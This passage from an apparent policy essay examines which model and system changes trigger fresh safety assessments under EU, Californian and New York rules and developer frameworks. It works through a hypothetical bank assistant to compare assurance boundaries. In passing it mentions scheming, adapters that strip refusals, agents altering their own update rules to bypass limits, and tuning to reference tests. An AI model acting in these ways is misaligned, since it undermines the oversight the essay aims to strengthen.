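The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk or have to publish a summary of the report. It still has to assess the new model itself. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

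These conditions are much better suited to catching changes in capabilities than changes in refusals. Benchmarks can show that a derivative has become no better at biology, but a derivative that has become more willing to help an attacker could get the same scores. The third condition covers behaviour and safeguards, but only *known* differences, and a developer that hasn't tested the derivative's refusals may not know of any. Another weakness is that a model that skipped external evaluation because it resembled the reference model can apparently serve as the reference for the next model once its own assessment is complete. Small differences could then accumulate without an outsider testing any of the later models.

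The code is stricter about changes that undermine the developer's reasons for calling a model safe enough. The report must list foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, much as a safety case states its scope. Further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use can each require an update if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. So can a change in how the model is used or integrated into products. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must complete a full assessment before releasing it. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, for instance by elapsed time or training computation.

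### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A developer that trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, with a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶.

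Adding up the computation this way prevents a developer from staying below the limit by splitting the training into stages. The law still doesn't cover ordinary customers, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation on the model. The hospital in the earlier example would have no duties under SB 53 even if it fine-tuned the largest model on the market.

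SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires these large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. As with planned changes to high-risk systems in the EU, the company largely decides which changes count as substantial, though the public can read its criteria.

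New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Faster reports could help regulators trace a harmful update while the developer can still identify the version involved. But developers report only after an incident, so the deadline doesn't determine when a modified model needs testing.

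### Developers' own triggers

Because California lets large developers decide where to draw the line, their safety frameworks matter more than voluntary policies usually would. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had an unusually precise trigger for a comprehensive assessment. A model needed one if its results on automated tests in risky fields had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective training computation would predict. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements also triggered one. The time limit is sensible because it covers many small updates even if no single one looks important. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

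OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers new frontier models and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework is therefore broader than a rule that covers only changes to a model's weights. The clause on smaller updates is harder to apply, because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether it brought an unexpected gain.

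Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

All three frameworks put most weight on whether a model has become more capable. This is a sound basis for an inability argument, but it can miss changes in behavior. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was no more dangerous in biology or cybersecurity than the version before it, so a trigger based only on capability would not have required a new assessment.

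### Which changes the rules reach

| Form of change | EU one-third threshold | EU code of practice | SB 53 | Company triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Only by another company | If it materially changes the model | If "substantial" | Mainly if capability rises |
| Online weight update | Only by another company | Once the effect is material | Unclear for a series of small updates | If gains are large or, at Anthropic in 2025, after six months |
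| Adapter swap | Rarely, because adapters need little computation | If the developer's swap has a material effect | If the developer's swap is "substantial" | Mainly if capability rises; at OpenAI, also when fine-tuning opens to customers |
| Retrieval update | No | A new search tool, but not routine new documents | Probably not | A major new feature at most |
| Persistent memory | No | A new memory feature, but not each user's saved text | Probably not | A major new feature at most |
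| In-context learning | No | No | No | No |
| Test-time training | Hardly ever | When the developer introduces it, if material | Unclear | When it brings a large gain |

The entries for SB 53 and the code are interpretations of their wording that no court has tested. Practice so far supports the entries for retrieval. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that built chatbots on GPT-4 using its own prompts and customers' documents. The company concluded that it had not become a model provider. A Swiss firm that builds AI agents for banks reached the same conclusion, partly because it hadn't altered the underlying model.

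None of the rules treats in-context learning as a modification, which is reasonable because the configuration stays the same. Persistent memory is a more serious gap. Launching a memory feature might trigger a new assessment under the code, but the text it saves over the following year would not trigger another unless someone noticed a material change. The code requires developers to monitor their models inside their own products, which could reveal such a change. But it sets no test for what has accumulated in one user's memory, and it does not cover a customer that adds memory to someone else's model.

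## Where to draw the assurance boundary

The assurance boundary is the line between changes that an assessment covers and changes that call for a new one. Its position differs between the rules for medical devices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and engineers also disagree about where it should be. The five main candidates are the base weights, all the weights including adapters, the full configuration, a declared range of permitted changes, and the system together with the process by which it changes.

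A hypothetical bank illustrates how much the choice of boundary matters. Its assistant answers customers' questions about accounts and loans, using a developer's model snapshot and an adapter from a specialist firm. Over 90 days, the bank refreshes the document index every night, replaces the adapter twice, moves to a new snapshot once and edits the standing prompt three times. The assistant also keeps a memory for each of 200,000 customers.

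### The base weights

If the boundary is the base weights, the bank reassesses once in the 90 days, when it moves to the new snapshot. The case for this boundary is that training largely determines what a model can do, and only a few companies can afford to train the most capable ones. Regulators therefore know whom to ask for tests, and the bank doesn't have to repeat the developer's biological weapons tests whenever a mortgage rate changes.

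*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, June 2026) argues that governing models alone misses capability gains made outside the model. Some come from letting a model compute for longer on each question. With one such technique, a Qwen3 model with four billion weights matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Others come from what engineers build around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A model can also gain capabilities from material its developer's testers never had, such as a government's classified data.

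Goemans and colleagues argue that cheap additions to a model let more people reach a given level of danger, even if the highest level stays the same. This is their answer to the objection that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve. They concede that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They would keep model governance and add measures for systems, organisations, agents and cloud providers.

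Dangerous capability is a smaller problem at the bank than changes in conduct. Goemans and colleagues think that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what those models can do, and that asking the systems' developers to repeat frontier safety work may not be useful. But this boundary also ignores changes in conduct. Either adapter swap could have made the assistant more likely to help a fraudster, and the bank would not have tested either swap.

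### All the weights

Including adapters in the boundary raises the number of reassessments to three. The two extra reassessments are worthwhile because a very small adapter can remove most of a model's refusals. The boundary is also easy to check, since the bank can hash every weight file it loads.

The main objection is that text can change behaviour as much as weights can. SE-Agent's refusals fell by nearly half when it read its own notes on earlier programming work, although its weights stayed the same. Suppose the bank's first two prompt edits only reword the greeting, while the third tells the assistant to recommend investments. The third edit creates new ways to harm customers but doesn't trigger a reassessment, whereas an adapter swap that only makes the assistant's letters more polite does. Test-time training would make the rule absurd, because every conversation would change the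 weights and so trigger a reassessment, even if the system always reset them afterwards.

### The full configuration

An assurance boundary around the full configuration includes later prompt edits. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), Hsu (a former acting head of the US agency that regulates national banks), Bankhwal and colleagues propose something close to this. Each deployed agent would have a separate "profile" tied to the model version, the surrounding software, the tools, the credentials, the hosting and the person accountable. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts, so an assessment of the product alone can't cover both. The federal agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI, so US banks lack official guidance on this.

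Under this boundary the bank must do 90 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 96 reassessments. If each takes a team one week, three months of changes require almost two years of work. If every customer's memory also changes once a week, that adds about 2.6 million new configurations, which would be impossible to assess.

The bank may not even be able to tell when its configuration has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an application's owner can't freeze the configuration it assessed if another company can update the model without notice.

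Hsu and colleagues reduce the burden by sorting the changes. A profile normally becomes void if the agent gets a new field of use or a more consequential kind of action, if the bank removes a critical control, or if a new model could alter the tested behaviour. Other changes need partial retesting or none. If many employees build agents on a shared platform, the bank can also give the platform a profile, which limits what any agent on it may do. If the platform breaches that limit, the profiles of all its agents become void.

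The proposal is still a working draft, and its minimum list of what identifies a deployment doesn't mention saved memories. It also moves away from a strict boundary around the configuration by letting a bank exempt some changes if it lists them and justifies the list.

### A declared range of changes

Such a list is the basis of the FDA's change control plans and, as *Update Opacity* (2026) notes, of the EU AI Act's exemption for systems that continue to learn. The list lets a company do the hard work once and then make routine changes quickly.

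The bank might declare that staff may refresh the index with the bank's own rates and terms, edit the prompt without adding tasks, and install any adapter that reaches preset pass marks. It would need evidence for each permission, such as results from testing the assistant on invented rate tables. Suppose that both adapters pass and that 89 refreshes only update rates and terms, but one other refresh adds investment guides from an outside firm. The bank would then reassess the assistant three times, for the guides, the third prompt edit and the new snapshot. A boundary around all the weights also led to three reassessments, but the new snapshot is the only change that requires one under both boundaries.

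Researchers have also tried to define a permitted range for the weights themselves. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a region T of possible weights in which every setting θ satisfies

average of φ(θ, x, y) ≤ δ

Here φ measures how badly the model does on an input x with the correct answer y, and δ is the highest average φ allowed. In the simplest case, T gives each weight its own interval. If a weight may lie between 0.48 and 0.53 and training moves it to 0.55, the method resets it to 0.53. Updates that stay inside the region keep the guarantee without a new test. But the guarantee covers only what φ measures, so a region certified for accuracy on loan questions could still contain a model that flatters customers into borrowing too much.

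Changes within a declared range can also add up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this risk for models that a company keeps fine-tuning and connecting to more tools.

Memory is especially hard to cover with a range. The bank could limit the assistant's memory of each customer to 2,000 words about their accounts, but it would need evidence that the assistant behaves safely with any memory within that limit. Checking each note separately wouldn't be enough, because notes that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination.

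### The system and its way of changing

The remaining option is to assess both the system and the procedure by which it changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for this because testing a system after every step is infeasible if it learns often and separately for each user. They want evaluators to study trajectories, the paths that a system's behaviour takes as it gains experience. Evaluators would map the kinds of behaviour a system can reach, estimate how likely each is, and forecast how the behaviour of a system in use will change.

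Evaluators first run copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a controlled test environment. They can write the inputs themselves, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they pause the system's learning and run ordinary tests. They use the results to train a monitor that predicts later behaviour from the system's current state and the inputs it is about to receive. After release, the monitor can warn the operator before harmful behaviour develops.

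The bank might simulate 1,000 customers for 90 days each and test every tenth day, for 9,000 rounds of testing. Even if no simulated customer's assistant went wrong, up to about 0.3% of the real customers' assistants, or 600, still could. This assumes that the simulated customers resemble the real ones. The bank would have evidence about ordinary memory growth and wouldn't need to reassess the assistant every time the assistant saved a note. The proposal doesn't cover the bank's snapshot and adapters, so the bank would need another rule for those.

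Pacchiardi and colleagues concede two possible obstacles. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow so fast that forecasts fail. If the difference between two copies of a system doubles every session, a difference of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten sessions, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten more sessions. The second is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into and seldom leaves. All 1,000 simulated customers could lead the system to a harmless pattern while a rare series of requests leads it to a harmful one. Good runs can't rule out either problem, though a single bad run can prove it exists, and an attacker can search for bad runs.

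Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid these problems, but say that only experiments can settle the question, and recommend starting with today's systems. They also regard their position as compatible with the view that testing agents thoroughly before release is already impossible because users keep building new kinds of agent from the same model. Studying trajectories, they say, would be part of testing such agents.

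The other three views that Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss hold that existing methods are enough. The first relies on output filters, which they expect to miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. The second relies on traditional online learning methods, in which researchers test a system fully after each step. This works for a series of well-defined tasks but not for an assistant that learns separately from every user. The third holds that red-teaming and trial fine-tuning already explore what a model could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that these methods leave out information about the experiences a particular system will have.

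Their answer on red-teaming is only partly convincing, because testing with simulated users before release is much like longer red-teaming. Forecasting is the newer part, but their one example is a prediction of how a language model's behaviour shifts within a single context, not over months of memory.

Developers can make forecasts easier by restricting how a system learns. For example, if each update shrinks the difference between two copies of the system by 10%, only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates. A developer can also stop learning after a set amount of experience, or pause it when regular tests show that behaviour has drifted too far. These limits work only while the learning procedure stays under control. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent able to modify its own update rule could alter or bypass these limits, so evaluators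 would have to assess the learning procedure as well.

### Dividing the claim among three companies

None of the five boundaries specifies who does the testing. The bank can't see how the developer trained the snapshot, and the developer may know nothing about the bank's documents. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that model providers, application developers and users control different components, and often no one sees the whole chain.

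*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries to reuse a developer's safety case for a customer, an imagined robot maker called RobotCorp that wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that the model couldn't cause severe harm through scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

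The case didn't transfer to RobotCorp. It covered only use inside Google and assumed Google's internal oversight, which RobotCorp wouldn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues took "severe" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The case also had unresolved objections.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply component safety cases, as makers of parts for cars and railways already do. Such a case sets out the conditions under which its claim holds and what the buyer must do. The bank's claim about fraud could be divided in this way:

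| Company | Its claim | What it assumes of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Snapshot S, without an adapter, refuses at least 99% of a fixed set of fraud requests | The bank keeps the developer's input filter switched on |
| Adapter maker | S with this adapter refuses at least 98% of the same requests | The developer serves exactly S, and the bank loads no other adapter |
| Bank | The complete assistant refuses at least 97%, including with a sample of customers' memories | The developer gives notice before replacing S or the filter, and the adapter maker tested the adapter on S |

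Each assumption has to match another company's promise. If the developer replaces S, the adapter maker has to retest the adapter, even though its file hasn't changed. If the bank edits its prompt, only the bank has to retest. The bank can't calculate its own figure from the other two companies' figures, because its prompt and the memories may weaken refusals that were strong in the earlier tests.

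RobotCorp's draft case covered three months and required revalidation whenever the model changed. The updated agent couldn't add code to the company's products until revalidation was complete. Barrett and colleagues used a fictional company, had no real test results and didn't finish the case, so the exercise is better evidence of why a developer's case fails to transfer than of how well a divided case would work.

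### Retesting only what a change affects

A company that has divided its evidence can also retest one part at a time. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes software to do this, the Composable Assurance Framework. It attaches a machine-readable claim to each component, with the measured value, the test conditions and a hash of the file tested. When engineers combine components, the software calculates claims for the combined system. For example, the robustness claim for two models that vote together might be the lower of their two scores. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it.

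In Zhao's case study, a chatbot answers from 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. Its operator adds 2,000 less reliable documents, with an accuracy of 0.80, and the framework calculates a new value without testing the merged collection:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

After several weeks of use, a check of 1,000 live answers shows that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The software alerts the engineers if the rate exceeds 3% and restores the previous version if it exceeds 4%.

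Neither automatic step is safe to rely on. The 0.92 measures the accuracy of the documents, not the answers. If half of the questions draw on the new documents, the average accuracy of the material used is only 0.875. A single document with instructions for fraud would barely change either figure. The rollback might not help, because Zhao attributes the errors to users asking about topics the documents cover poorly, and the previous version would probably cover them no better. Zhao presents the case study as an illustration and acknowledges that the framework works best for measurable evidence. For matters such as ethics, it would also require an expert's signed approval.

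*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) leaves more to human judgement. Staff record how strongly each piece of evidence depends on each component, and a table then determines how a change to a component affects that evidence.

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
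| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the bank rated the index as relevant to its evidence on fraud and each nightly refresh as a patch, the 90 refreshes would need no work, even if together they replaced every document. Srivastava acknowledges that the table doesn't account for how small changes add up and advises organisations to set a limit on their total. Nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

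Abraham and Bucknall start from what a change does to behaviour. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty for companies that host models:

- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation. It applies when scores on a set of benchmarks shift by more than a threshold, when refusals change significantly, or when a new dangerous capability appears.
- A behavioural drift trigger requires updated documentation when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts have moved too far.
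- A component trigger requires the company to log and disclose changes to parts such as the prompt, filters, retrieval system or routing within a fixed period.

Under this approach, the bank would log all three prompt edits and do a full re-evaluation only if one of them, for example, weakened refusals. The work is proportionate to each edit's effect, but the bank has to run the safety tests after every edit to find out which duty applies. If it runs them with the system's memory empty, it will miss any change that appears only for customers with long histories.

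Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count. They warn that companies could tune their systems to the reference tests while behaviour outside those tests drifts, and that changing the tests or keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The proposal also fits hosted services better than downloadable models, which anyone can modify.

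### Different boundaries for different claims

The bank doesn't have to choose one boundary for the whole assistant. It makes several claims about it, and each depends on different components.

| The bank's claim | Changes in the 90 days that call for a new test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't give serious help with a biological weapon | The new snapshot | 1 |
| It refuses at least 97% of requests for help with fraud | The snapshot, both adapter swaps and all three prompt edits | 6, plus regular tests with samples of memory |
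| It quotes current mortgage rates correctly | All the changes to the index, adapter, snapshot and prompt | 96 |
| It can't move more than €500 without the customer's approval, because the payment server blocks the transfer | None | 0 |

The first claim is a capability ceiling. It still holds after the adapter swaps if the developer has already tested a version trained to be as dangerous as possible, but it would not hold after a refresh that added dangerous biological documents. A refusal rate has no similar safety margin, because a modest amount of fine-tuning or a few lines of text can lower it.

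The mortgage claim needs by far the most tests, but they take little effort because software can compare the quoted rates with the bank's own table every night. The payment claim needs none because the limit is outside the model. It would need a new test if the bank changed the payment server or gave the assistant another way to move money. The fraud claim is the most difficult of the four because it depends on nearly everything the bank changes and, with 200,000 memories, can be tested only by sampling.

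Regulators could also require companies to state a boundary for each claim. A single threshold, such as the EU's one-third of the original training computation, would not trigger a reassessment for the bank's adapters or its third prompt edit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that the test for substantial modification include changes in the whole system's behaviour, and that continuous monitoring inform periodic reassessments in place of full recertification. Under such a rule, the bank could repeat its fraud tests after a prompt edit without repeating the developer's assessment of biological weapons risks.
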